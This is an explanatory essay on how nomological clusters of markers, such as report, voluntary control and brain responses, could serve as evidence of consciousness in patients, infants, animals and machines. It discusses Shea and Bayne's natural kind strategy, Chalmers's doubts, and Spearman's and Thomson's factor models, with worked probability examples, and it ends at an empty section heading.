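# Nomological clusters as evidence for a common underlying property such as consciousness

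## Why single signs of consciousness are not enough

A nomological cluster is a set of observable features that occur together more often than chance would predict, so finding some of them gives a reason to expect the others. In *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne applied this idea to patients with severe brain damage who wake and sleep but show no awareness of their surroundings. To tell whether such a patient is conscious, they proposed gathering many possible signs of consciousness, checking whether the signs occur together, and asking whether one underlying property best explains the pattern. Researchers have since extended this approach to infants, animals and machines. The case for it starts with the weakness of relying on one sign at a time.

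### Consciousness and its markers

The word "consciousness" has several senses. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with having a toothache or seeing a red wall. Information is access-conscious if it is available to guide many kinds of behaviour at once, such as report, planning and memory. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block also claims that phenomenal properties are distinct from every cognitive or functional property, though he treats this claim as controversial. The debate over clusters concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is what "consciousness" means in that debate when it has no qualifier.

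One property can be evidence for another even if the two are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* entry gives the example of fever, which is evidence of influenza even though a person can have either without the other. Similarly, an animal's ability to use the same information in many ways might be evidence that it has experiences. Markers of consciousness are observable features of behaviour or the brain that provide such evidence, though further evidence can defeat it.

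Blindsight is the standard example of how a marker of consciousness can mislead. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of the visual field. When an experimenter presses them to guess about an object in that region, they often answer far better than chance. The correct answers alone would suggest conscious sight, yet the patients report no experience of the object. Psychologists try to produce a similar split between performance and reported experience in healthy people. One method is masking, in which a second stimulus, shown close to the first in time or space, makes the first harder to see. Experimenters commonly flash a word for a few hundredths of a second and then replace it with a pattern. If the word still biases a later response, the subject's brain has processed it, but the bias alone does not prove that the subject consciously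 perceived the word.

### Where the everyday markers run out

To judge whether healthy adults are conscious of something, people rely on verbal report, deliberate action and later memory. Report usually carries the most weight, and David Chalmers's *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1998) describes how researchers extend it. A person who says she sees a table is counted as conscious of the table. Nobody thinks she has to say the words, so the criterion widens from what people report to what they could report. In experiments with monkeys, researchers train the animal to press a bar in response to what it sees, and they count the stimulus as consciously perceived if information about it seems available for an arbitrary response. Chalmers calls this wider criterion direct availability for global control, or global availability for short. He includes "direct" partly to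 exclude blindsight, where the patient can use the information only indirectly.

In ordinary life these markers agree. What people say about their experiences fits their facial expressions and actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this agreement is a large part of why it is reasonable to believe that other people are conscious.

Signs of consciousness can conflict even in adults who can speak. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the halves of the brain, and these "split-brain" patients usually deny seeing objects that appear in the left half of the visual field. Yet they spontaneously use information about those objects to pursue their goals, whereas people with blindsight need coaxing. Shea and Bayne take this spontaneous use as a reason to think the perceptions are conscious despite the denial. Someone who treats verbal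 reports as decisive would conclude that the perceptions are not conscious.

Newborn infants cannot report anything, and it is unclear how well they can remember particular events or deliberately control what they do. Concluding from this that they are unconscious would assume that consciousness requires those abilities, which is part of what is in dispute.

This problem has been studied most in patients in the vegetative state. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in that state for five months after a car accident. On each trial, a recorded voice told her to spend 30 seconds imagining either playing tennis or visiting the rooms of her home. Brain areas involved in planning movement became more active on the tennis trials, and areas involved in navigation became more active on the house trials. Her brain activity was indistinguishable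 from that of 34 healthy volunteers. Owen's group concluded that she was conscious "beyond any doubt".

Shea and Bayne find the result striking but think the phrase is too strong. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, in his commentary on the study, treated report as the only measure of consciousness. On that view there is no evidence about the woman either way, because she reported nothing. Other critics suggested that the words had set off the activity automatically. But the activity lasted the full thirty seconds, while the automatic effects of hearing a word typically fade within a fraction of a second. A healthy volunteer who merely heard a sentence about a man playing tennis also showed no such response in the movement area. Shea and Bayne conclude that the scans are fairly strong evidence that the woman was deliberately imagining, and hence that she was conscious. This doesn't settle whether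 patients who produce no response are conscious, since some of them may have failed to hear or understand the instruction.

Animals lack language, and sceptics doubt that their other behaviour can make up for it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux regards verbal report as the gold standard for evidence of consciousness. He argues that much of what people call a fear response, in humans as well as other mammals, comes from a defensive circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, a rat's freezing at a tone is weaker evidence that it consciously feels fear than an observer would naturally assume.

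With machines, the likely mistake is to attribute consciousness to a system that lacks it. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes tests by their sensitivity, which is how reliably they pick out conscious systems, and their specificity, which is how rarely they pick out systems that are not conscious. Following a command is a highly specific test in human patients, because unconscious people hardly ever do it, but it is not very sensitive, because a conscious patient may be deaf or may not understand. In an artificial intelligence system, the same test is arguably sensitive but not specific, because software can follow commands whether or not it has any experience. A marker's good record in one population is therefore not enough reason to trust it in another.

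### The validation problem

Researchers have responded by proposing new markers that require neither speech nor movement. One is the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse through the scalp disturbs the cortex, electrodes record the electrical response, and the index measures how complex that response is. Another marker is a brain response to a break in a pattern of sounds. The subject hears several sequences that each end on a deviant tone, then one that contains no deviant tone and so breaks the overall pattern. The response typically comes about 300 milliseconds after the break. Researchers have already used markers like these with infants and unresponsive patients.

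Such a test may be easy to run on an infant and still provide no evidence about experience. Bayne and Shea (2020), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, use the term "validation challenge" for the problem of justifying a response as an indicator of consciousness in exactly those cases where the everyday markers are unclear. Suppose an infant's brain registers the broken pattern of tones. Either the infant consciously noticed it, or the infant brain can detect such patterns without consciousness. Measuring the test's sensitivity would require a group of infants known to be conscious, and measuring its specificity would require a group known not to be. Researchers could form these groups only if they already had another way to tell which infants are conscious.

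Bayne and colleagues suggest checking a test's predictions in patients against whether the patients later recover full consciousness. This helps only partly, because a correct prediction is still indirect evidence. A brain could be in good shape for recovery without being conscious on the day of the scan. For infants, animals and machines, it is much less obvious what outcome to check against.

### Three answers that Bayne and Shea reject

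One way to meet the challenge is to replace the concept of consciousness with something easier to measure, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider did in 2017. They argued that the word "consciousness" covers three different things, which are wakefulness, the global availability of information, and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own mental processes). They set wakefulness aside and took the question of whether a system is conscious to mean whether it has global availability or metacognition.

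Bayne and Shea grant that science sometimes splits a concept in two. Before Joseph Black's work in the eighteenth century, nobody clearly distinguished heat from temperature. But Black's successors could use the two new concepts to explain everything the old one had covered. Dehaene and his colleagues give no comparable argument, so they may be talking about something other than consciousness. A person who asks whether a newborn feels pain is not obviously asking whether information is globally available in the newborn's brain. Bayne and Shea add that existing definitions of global availability and metacognition are too loose to tell an experimenter what to measure in an unfamiliar organism. Their objection requires anyone who would replace the concept of consciousness to justify doing so, but it leaves open that someone could.

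A more cautious answer is to keep the concept and look for correlations. If a new marker correlates closely with report, voluntary control and memory in people who have all of these, researchers may trust it elsewhere. Bayne and colleagues discuss a similar approach, which defends a new test as a variant of an accepted one. On this approach, since doctors already treat a patient's visible obedience to commands as evidence of consciousness, they should also accept obedience that only a scanner can detect.

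By itself, correlation with the old markers supports using a new marker only in people who display the old ones. It doesn't support using the new marker in a newborn or a vegetative patient, in whom there is little or nothing for it to correlate with. Bayne and Shea raise a further, more serious objection. A scientific measure should be able to correct everyday judgements as well as add to them, as thermometers now correct people's sense of what is hot. If the only evidence for a new marker is its agreement with the everyday markers, then every disagreement counts against the new marker, and it can never be used to correct everyday judgements.

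The remaining answer derives markers from a theory of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available throughout the brain, and its supporters use the theory to justify treating the brain's response to broken patterns of tones as a marker. Supporters of the perturbational complexity index have appealed to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure. A marker justified by a theory could take precedence over everyday markers, because its justification would not depend on agreeing with them.

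A marker derived from a theory of consciousness would be only as credible as the theory. Bayne and Shea point out that no such theory has wide support, and Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously, with no sign of convergence. Most of these theories describe adult humans, and it is often unclear what they imply about anything else. Global workspace theory, for instance, does not yet specify what would count as the right kind of workspace in an arbitrary system. Justifying markers by theory also risks circularity. Researchers need markers to tell which subjects or states are conscious before they can test a theory, so a theory that rests on those markers cannot be their only justification.

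### Chalmers's doubt

Chalmers draws a sceptical lesson from the same materials. There is no "consciousness meter", he says, so every experiment on the neural basis of consciousness relies on a principle that connects something observable to experience, and the experimenter must accept the principle before interpreting any data. He reconstructs the reasoning in three steps:

1. Consciousness goes with global availability (the bridging principle, which the experimenter assumes).
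2. Global availability goes with neural process N (the experimental finding).
3. Therefore consciousness goes with neural process N.

Suppose N is a rhythm of 40 cycles per second in the cortex, a popular candidate in the 1990s. As long as the rhythm accompanies global availability, it can serve as a "signature" of consciousness. If the rhythm occurs without global availability, step 2 fails for that case, and there is no reason left to connect the rhythm with experience. A test tube that oscillates 40 times a second is almost certainly not conscious, and Chalmers thinks the same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. He writes that "the primary criterion for consciousness will always remain the functional property we started with".

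Chalmers (1996) states the consequences more strongly in *The Conscious Mind*. He argues that only the starting principles connect physical data to experience, so no data could support a conclusion that contradicts them. If consciousness ever occurs without the functional processes that accompany it in familiar cases, nobody could have even indirect evidence of it. No scan could then provide evidence that a vegetative patient who meets none of the everyday criteria is conscious, though the patient might be.

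The argument is persuasive when the only evidence for a new marker is its correlation with an old one. It is less clearly decisive when there are many markers. Chalmers allows that researchers may refine their bridging principles as they work, and he defends his own principle by inference to the best explanation. He observes a detailed match between experience and available information in his own case and posits the simplest law that would explain it. If this kind of reasoning can be used to choose the starting criterion, anyone who claims that it could never be used to revise the criterion later needs a further argument.

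### Using the pattern among many markers

Shea and Bayne reply by comparing dirt with hepatitis C. Dirt has no hidden nature, and it makes little sense to suppose that something could look exactly like dirt and not be dirt. If consciousness also has no hidden nature, the everyday criteria are all we have to go on. Hepatitis does have a hidden nature, which doctors did not know when they first diagnosed it from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Investigators then noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks that suggested contaminated food or water, while another had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission. Researchers later connected the second variety with blood transfusions. They looked for the mechanisms behind these patterns and found several distinct viruses. Doctors still use the old symptoms as a rough guide, but a test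 for the virus can now overrule them.

Bayne and Shea recommend the same procedure for consciousness and call it the natural kind strategy. Researchers would list many candidate markers, including report and voluntary control, and treat every marker as open to challenge. They would then test whether the markers appear and disappear together as people fall asleep, undergo anaesthesia or become aware of one stimulus after another. If the markers cluster, researchers would look for the cause of the cluster, which could justify a new marker in a subject who shows none of the old ones. The strategy does not require a finished theory of consciousness, so it counts as "theory-light" in the philosopher Jonathan Birch's classification.

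The strategy still needs an initial list of tests. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch describe a version of the strategy that starts with every initially plausible test and removes the poor ones through later rounds of comparison. But researchers disagree about which tests other than verbal report are initially plausible. Supporters of global workspace theory look to working memory and attention, while supporters of integrated information theory doubt that any functional marker is relevant. Bayne and Shea also accept that the strategy fails if no natural kind corresponds to the word "consciousness", and they regard whether one does as an open empirical question.

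## What makes a set of signs a nomological cluster

Before researchers can find out whether a list of candidate markers clusters, they need to know what would count as clustering. Shea and Bayne offer a definition with two conditions. A set of markers forms a nomological cluster if and only if:

1. the markers occur together "better than chance (given background theory)", and
2. observing some of them supports an inductive inference to others in the set.

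"Nomological" means relating to laws of nature. The markers in a nomological cluster should occur together for a lasting natural reason, so that someone who has seen a few of them can rely on finding more.

### Better than chance

If two markers are unrelated, the rate at which both appear is the product of their separate rates. For example, if each appears in half of all cases, both will appear in about a quarter. Markers that cluster appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated.

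A hidden property could produce the excess. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 cases have the property. Each marker appears in 90% of the cases with the property and 10% of the cases without it, and the markers vary independently within each group. Each marker therefore appears in 450 cases with the property and 50 without it, or half of all cases. Any two markers appear together in 405 cases with the property (90% of 450) and 5 without it (10% of 50). That makes 410 cases, or 41%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

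An observer can use the same counts to work out what to expect in a single case. Before she looks, a given marker has a 50% chance of being present. Once she has seen one marker, the chance that a particular second marker is present is 410 out of 500, or 82%. Any three markers appear together in 365 cases, so once she has seen two, the chance that a particular third is present is 365 out of 410, or 89%.

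| Markers seen so far | Chance that the next marker is present | Chance that the hidden property is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 82% | 90% |
| Two | 89% | 98.8% |
| Three | 90% | 99.9% |

The middle column levels off at 90% because even a case that certainly has the property has a 10% chance of lacking any given marker. For any two markers, 180 of the 1,000 cases have one but not the other. Shea and Bayne expect such mismatches because any inference from one marker to another can fail. They require only that the markers be associated.

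Identifying a cluster also does not require a gold standard, a test that always gives the right answer. An observer who had never heard of the hidden property could calculate the whole middle column by counting markers. Only the last column depends on the assumption that the property exists. The definition of a cluster does not include such a property, and other arrangements could produce the same counts, so inferring one underlying property from a cluster requires a separate argument.

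### What background theory changes

Shea and Bayne do not explain the phrase "given background theory", but their remarks on sleep suggest reading "chance" as including whatever association known factors, such as wakefulness, already predict. Many abilities and brain responses disappear when a person falls asleep, so in a sample that mixes sleeping and waking people, these will occur together far more often than the product of their rates. But sleep changes much besides consciousness, and Shea and Bayne want researchers to separate the effects of wakefulness from those of consciousness.

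Suppose the hidden property in the invented example is simply wakefulness. Across the whole sample, two markers appear together in 41% of cases instead of the 25% expected by chance. Among waking people, each marker appears in 90% of cases, so both should appear together by chance in 81%, and they do. A researcher who takes wakefulness into account therefore has no excess left to explain.

On this reading, the background theory must exclude the property that the markers are supposed to indicate. If it included that property, the excess would vanish in the same way, and the markers would no longer count as a cluster once their cause was found. Researchers who disagree about what consciousness is may also disagree about which factors belong in the background. Attention is a hard case because, on some theories, it helps to make information conscious.

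Background theory also accounts for overlaps between the markers. In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012), Shea lists verbal report and voluntary action among the initial evidence for consciousness, and he points out that reporting is a voluntary action. Part of the association between them therefore follows from what the words mean. Background theory can also explain why a marker is missing. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may be unable to report what they see even though they can act on it and remember it. Because the language damage explains the missing report, its absence is only weak evidence against consciousness.

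### From some markers to the rest

For two markers in a fixed set of cases, the condition about induction seems to add nothing. These two statements are equivalent:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

P(B given A) > P(B)

If A and B occur together more often than chance would predict in the cases an observer has counted, seeing A in one of those cases already raises the probability of B. The requirement that the signs support induction matters when she draws conclusions about other cases.

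Shea illustrates this with aphasia. Some patients understand speech well but speak haltingly and ungrammatically, and they typically have damage to Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. Others speak fluently but understand little, and their damage lies further back, in the left temporal lobe. A clinician can therefore predict where the damage is from a patient's fluency and comprehension. She can also apply findings from earlier patients to new ones. If a group of patients with Broca's aphasia showed little semantic priming (the effect of one word on the processing of a related word), she would expect little in the next patient with halting speech and good comprehension.

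Shea argues that predictions of this kind can still be useful when some cases are sorted into the wrong group, though they will fail if such errors become common enough.

### Why a cluster differs from a checklist

A checklist gives a case credit for each marker it shows, which leaves open where to set the pass mark. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* raises the question of whether one indicator would be enough to conclude that a species is conscious and, if not, how many the species should meet. Whether the indicators cluster is a separate question, and a pass mark can obscure the answer.

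If five markers each appear in half of all cases, and a case passes when it shows at least three, then half of the cases pass whether the markers are unrelated or cluster as in the invented example. But when the markers cluster, nearly every case shows either nearly all of them or hardly any, so only about 8% of cases show two or three, compared with 62.5% when the markers are unrelated. If the markers are unrelated, a case that shows three of them is also no more likely than any other case to show the remaining two.

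More elaborate scoring systems also differ from a test for clustering. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model with 206 indicators. Experts state how confident they are that a system has each indicator, and the model converts their judgements into a probability that the system is conscious. It calculates this probability separately for several theoretical stances, which differ over which indicators matter, and then takes a weighted average. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents another layered model and contrasts it with the natural kind strategy. This model takes the structure of consciousness as an input, and indicators on the same level correlate because the model gives them a common parent. Researchers using the natural kind strategy instead hope to discover the structure from the correlations. A scoring model can combine evidence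 once someone has justified the links between indicators and consciousness, but building those links into the model does not justify them.

The signs in a cluster can also be related in ways that counting them would miss. Shea and Bayne mention that one test might be good evidence of consciousness only in subjects who pass another. Bayne and Shea add that a case can fully belong to a kind even when most or all of the kind's usual signs are suppressed. For instance, a person can carry the hepatitis C virus without jaundice or fever.

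### Hepatitis, from symptoms to virus

In the history of hepatitis, a cluster led to a better test. Doctors recognised the illness by its symptoms, but investigators had found one form that spread in outbreaks and another, related to blood transfusions, that took longer to appear. These narrower clusters supported predictions that jaundice and fever alone did not. For example, a long incubation period gave an investigator reason to ask about transfusions and less reason to expect an outbreak nearby.

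Researchers traced these patterns to viruses, at first hepatitis A and hepatitis B. Some blood-borne cases involved neither virus, and doctors called them "non-A, non-B". Shea and Bayne stress that doctors diagnosed and treated this form of hepatitis before they had any sure way to tell who was infected. Tests of liver inflammation, the patient's history and the exclusion of other causes together gave a good but inconclusive indication. In 1989 researchers identified the hepatitis C virus, and doctors can now detect its genetic material directly.

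The direct test can correct judgments based on symptoms, even though researchers first used symptoms to decide whom to study. This is not circular. Shea uses probabilities to show why the symptoms need not remain the most trustworthy evidence just because they came first.

With some changes, the earlier numbers illustrate his point. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a virus. An old sign appears in 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others, while a new test is positive in 99% of infected patients and 1% of the others. Suppose too that the sign and the test err independently. Among patients who show the old sign, 90% are infected, so the sign is good evidence. But among those who show the sign and test negative, there will be on average 4.5 infected patients and 49.5 uninfected ones, so the chance of infection is about 8%. A doctor can therefore consistently trust the sign in general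 and trust the test over the sign when they disagree.

Shea also explains how researchers could find the better test. Even if they are only moderately confident that any one patient with the sign is infected, they can be very confident that most patients in a large group with the sign are. They can then look for features that are common in that group and rare outside it. These features may identify infected individuals better than the original sign does.

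### What accounts of natural kinds add

Neither condition mentions what produces a cluster. Philosophers' accounts of natural kinds usually do, and they differ over how much to require.

The strictest account requires an inner essence. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam popularized the view that the word "water" refers to a substance with a certain underlying nature. That nature, being H2O, explains why water is transparent, drinkable and able to dissolve sugar. Matthew Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2014) describes the essence as the common cause of the familiar properties. This account requires much more than the two conditions, since a set of markers could satisfy both without a single inner property underlying it.

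Essences suit chemical kinds better than biological ones. In *Fuzziness in the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Henry Taylor explains that as a new biological or psychological kind evolves, some properties disappear and others emerge over a long period, so there is no fixed set of properties that every member must have. Taylor knows of no thinker who explicitly defends essences for psychological kinds. Shea and Bayne accept as a natural kind any property that supports induction because of natural laws or principles, and they do not require it to have an essence.

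Richard Boyd's account replaces the essence with a homeostatic mechanism, a causal process that keeps the properties together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) lists three features of a homeostatic property cluster: the properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and the kind has fuzzy boundaries. Taylor adds that several mechanisms may work together and that some properties may sustain others. Boyd's account excludes groups of things that share properties by coincidence. The two conditions exclude such groups only if coincidences never support induction.

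A mechanism can also operate at more than one level. *From Checklists to Clusters* gives the example of human intelligence. Within a person, brain development and executive control help keep reasoning, memory and perception together. Across a population, schooling and shared culture affect which abilities go together. Consciousness researchers face a similar choice of level, since markers might vary together within one person who falls asleep and wakes up, or across a ward of patients with different injuries. Markers that cluster at one level may not cluster at the other.

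For Ruth Millikan, a shared history can explain why features cluster, in place of a homeostatic mechanism. Members of a species resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors through a process that copies features fairly faithfully. Nothing inside each animal has to hold its features together the way a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. Slater gives the example of two species of fruit fly that look almost identical but do not interbreed. Their resemblance may be due to common ancestry and the absence of anything that has since made them diverge, so homeostasis is a poor description of it.

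Slater proposes to drop the requirement of a mechanism. He argues that a mechanism is not sufficient for reliable prediction, because mechanisms can fail, as when bad wiring keeps a thermostat from holding a steady temperature. If fruit flies can form a kind without a homeostatic mechanism, a mechanism is not necessary either. Slater also takes up a circularity that the philosopher Carl Craver identified in Boyd's account. If two cases belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism operates in both, we must already know how to sort mechanisms into kinds.

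In Slater's view, a cluster's usefulness for prediction depends on a kind of stability he calls "cliquish". A set of properties is stable in this sense when many different parts of the set make the whole cluster probable, and would still do so if circumstances changed in ways relevant to the science in question. An individual need not keep the properties for long. A person might gain and lose all the markers of consciousness many times a day, and the set would still be stable if the markers came and went together.

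Slater's account is close to Shea and Bayne's second condition, but it explicitly requires the induction to hold up under change. Bayne and Shea's later definition of a natural kind goes further than Slater's, because it requires the properties to cluster "for a univocal reason". But they also accept Boyd's homeostatic clusters, so that reason can be a process rather than a single property that accounts for every marker.

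The choice of account affects how to treat a subject who shows only a few markers. For Boyd, a case with only some of the properties may not be clearly inside or outside the kind. Taylor applies this to perception and concludes that supposed examples of unconscious perception are more plausibly cases where it is indeterminate whether the state is a perception at all. Bayne and Shea also accept borderline cases, but for them a case's status depends on whether, or to what degree, the process that produces the markers is at work, not on how many markers are visible. A newborn with two of eight markers could be a borderline case on Boyd's account and fully conscious on theirs.

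### Whether the two conditions are too weak

Taken literally, the two conditions admit some sets that no one would call discoveries. For example, a patient's temperature in Celsius perfectly predicts her temperature in Fahrenheit. The phrase "given background theory" helps exclude this case, because anyone who knows how the scales are related already expects the agreement. Repeated versions of one measure are nearly as uninformative. If a volunteer says that she saw a flash, nods and presses a button marked "yes", her three responses will agree, but they may all express a single judgement.

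Requiring a variety of markers would exclude sets like these. Shea's list of candidates includes brain rhythms, connections between the cortex and the thalamus, and effects on performance that few people would think of as signs of consciousness. In one task, a volunteer briefly sees the word "frigid" and then has to complete "fri-" with any other word. People who consciously saw "frigid" tend to avoid it and answer, for example, "fright". When the experimenter masks the word so that people don't consciously see it, they tend to answer "frigid". An association between this effect and a brain rhythm would be more informative than one between two ways of saying yes. But even very different markers can share a flaw in how an experimenter collects them.

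Accidental sets are harder to exclude. Slater discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a fair roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row. An observer who sees the first fifty spins and predicts red on the next would be correct, but would have no good reason for the prediction. The second condition excludes this case if "supports induction" means that the prediction is justified as well as correct, but not if it means only that the prediction is correct.

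However, a pattern shouldn't be excluded just because it began by accident. Slater borrows a medical example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have believed that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A, because the small group they descend from happened to lack the gene variant for type B. With a slightly different founding group, the pattern might never have arisen. Yet a doctor can rely on it when she considers a transfusion, since nothing she might do to the patient would change it. The problem with the roulette streak is that the next spin could easily break it.

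Stability across conditions also excludes some sets whose signs have a lasting common cause that is too broad. Suppose a researcher examines a mixture of living people and corpses. Heartbeat, breathing and verbal report occur together far more often than by chance, and finding a heartbeat makes report much more likely. The set satisfies both conditions, but the obvious property behind it is being alive. If the researcher included patients under general anaesthesia, they would find heartbeats without verbal report.

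Some properties support more inductions than others. Shea and Bayne give the example of positive charge, which belongs to things as different as a positron and the sun. It is a perfectly natural property, but we can infer very little else about an object from its positive charge. They say that if consciousness were like this, their method would still be appropriate but harder to apply. Taylor reports a related requirement among defenders of Boyd's view, that the clustered properties be scientifically relevant. This would exclude arbitrary additions to a cluster, but researchers with different theories of consciousness may not agree on what is relevant.

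None of these criteria has a universal threshold. Slater holds that sciences can reasonably differ over how many properties a cluster needs, how strongly part of it must predict the rest, and which changes of circumstance it must persist through. Shea and Bayne suggest starting with a few well-tested markers and a narrow range of cases: people who are awake, asleep or anaesthetised, drawn from healthy volunteers, vegetative patients and clearly conscious patients with relevant brain damage. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* considers a much wider range of cases, including animals and artificial systems, and leaves open whether any cluster there can support generalisation. A set of markers might be a nomological cluster among adult humans but not in that larger population, so a claim to have found one should specify the population and conditions in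 which it holds.

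## From a cluster to a single underlying property

If researchers found that report, voluntary control, memory and several brain responses form a nomological cluster, they would know that these markers go together, but not yet why. The claim that one property produces them all rests on inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the hypotheses that could account for the evidence and accepting the one that, if true, would explain it best. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles from a cough, a fever and a rash.

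Shea argues that if people can keep predicting some markers from others, and this is not luck, then the markers go together for some natural reason. He calls the property that accounts for this a natural kind property. It is hard to deny that there is some reason, but that reason might involve many properties, none of which explains the whole cluster.

Slater criticises the philosopher Michael Devitt for a similar jump. Devitt argues that generalisations about a species hold because its members share an inner, probably genetic, property, and he asks what else could explain them. Slater sees no reason to assume that clusters have only one kind of explanation. Some may have no deeper explanation. Every up quark, one of the particles that make up protons, has the same spin, charge and mass, and it may be a fundamental law that these properties occur together.

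The markers of consciousness are unlikely to be like that, because they belong to brains and behaviour, which have parts and causes. Four explanations are more plausible:

- One factor produces all the markers.
- The markers produce or strengthen one another.
- The markers depend on overlapping sets of smaller processes, and no single process accounts for the cluster.
- The researchers chose their cases in a way that makes unrelated markers look related.

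Flawed measurement of the markers, or natural selection that favoured several traits at once, could also produce a cluster. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same cluster.

### Screening off

Air pressure explains why a falling barometer tends to precede a storm. Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, which means that their correlation vanishes once the pressure is held fixed. In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this condition part of his account of common causes. For two markers A and B and a factor C, it requires that:

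P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given C)

and that the same holds when C is absent.

The invented example of 1,000 cases satisfies the condition because, once an observer knows whether a case has the hidden property, seeing one marker does not change the chance of seeing another.

Researchers cannot hold consciousness fixed directly, so they have to use a stand-in, such as a brain response. If the stand-in is imperfect, some of the correlation between the markers remains. In the invented example, suppose a researcher uses a third marker as her stand-in and looks only at the 500 cases that show it. Each of the other two markers appears in 82% of these cases, so they would appear together in about 67% if they were independent. They actually appear together in 73%. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the markers have no common cause, when the correlation remains because her stand-in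 is imperfect.

Screening off can also mislead in the other direction, because an intermediate step in a causal chain screens off what comes before it from what comes after. For example, suppose noticing a word causes a person to remember it, and remembering it causes her to report it a minute later. Remembering the word then screens off noticing it from reporting it, but it did not cause her to notice the word.

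Shea considers a sceptic who puts consciousness at the start of such a chain. On this view, consciousness makes information globally available, and global availability produces every marker. Researchers could then detect consciousness only by detecting availability. Shea compares this to a comedy duo in which one member never speaks. With your eyes shut, you can tell that the silent member is there only from what his partner says, but you could open your eyes or reach out and touch him. Similarly, if consciousness is distinct from availability, it would be surprising for it to have no other effects that a brain scan or a behavioural test could detect. This is a reason to keep looking for such effects, though it does not guarantee that anyone will recognise them.

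### One factor behind four markers

Intelligence researchers faced the problem of inferring a single cause long before consciousness researchers did. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He inferred that a general intelligence contributes to performance in all of them. Spearman and his colleagues later developed a test of this idea that uses only the correlations between scores.

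The test also applies to markers of consciousness if researchers can score them by degree. Suppose each of four markers, A to D, is a weighted sum of one common factor and an influence that affects only that marker. A marker's correlation with the common factor is its "loading". If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between any two markers is the product of their loadings:

| | B | C | D |
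|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | | | 0.42 |

A researcher would see these six correlations but not the factor or the loadings. She can still check for a single factor by dividing the four markers into two pairs, which she can do in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs:

- AB and CD: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- AC and BD: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
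- AD and BC: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings. This equality is Spearman's tetrad condition, and most sets of six correlations do not satisfy it. For instance, if A and B also influenced each other and their correlation rose to 0.80, the first product would be 0.336 and the other two would stay at 0.3024.

The researcher can calculate the loadings of a factor she has never observed. To find A's loading, she multiplies the correlation of A with B by the correlation of A with C, divides by the correlation of B with C, and takes the square root. Here 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9.

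The condition tests one-factor explanations because they can fail it. If one passes, a single factor could have produced the correlations, but so could other causal arrangements.

### The same correlations from overlapping parts

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. He threw dice to generate scores on imaginary tests, with some of the dice shared between tests. In the theory he developed from this work, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate to the extent that their samples overlap.

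To apply this to the four markers, suppose there are 10,000 elements that vary independently and by the same amount. Marker A draws on a random 81% of them, B on 64%, C on 49% and D on 36%. Each marker's score is the sum of the elements it draws on. A therefore uses 8,100 elements and B uses 6,400, and on average they share 5,184. Their expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

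5,184 ÷ √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72

C uses 4,900 elements and D uses 3,600, and they share 1,764 on average. Their expected correlation is 1,764 ÷ √(4,900 × 3,600), or 0.42. The other four correlations also match those in the table, so Thomson's model satisfies the tetrad condition as well as Spearman's does.

The elements shared by all four markers do not fully explain the correlations, even if they count as a common cause. There are about 914 of these elements on average. If a researcher held them all fixed, A and B would still correlate at about 0.68 and C and D at about 0.26. Much of the correlation comes from elements that only two or three of the markers share.

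A different quantity, the total of all 10,000 elements in each case, does remove the correlations. Among cases with the same total, the expected correlations between the markers are zero. Across all cases, the markers' expected correlations with the total are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the same as the loadings on Spearman's factor. Yet the total only summarises the elements and produces nothing itself, just as a country's total income summarises what its residents earn and is not a further source of anyone's wages. So even if researchers found a quantity that screened off every marker from every other, it might be a summary and not a cause.

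Studying more markers of the same kind would not distinguish the single-factor model from Thomson's. If each new marker draws on a random sample of the elements, Thomson's model predicts that its correlations will also fit a single factor. A larger study could show that both models are wrong, but correlations that fit one would also fit the other.

The markers of consciousness could plausibly correlate because they depend on overlapping sets of processes, even if no single property produces them all. To report a flash of light, a volunteer has to detect it, retain the information for a moment, understand the instructions and choose a response. Remembering the flash later requires some of these processes and some others. If many such processes vary independently, report and memory will still correlate because they share some of them. A theorist could call the whole collection "consciousness",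 but doing so would not show that one property explains the cluster.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

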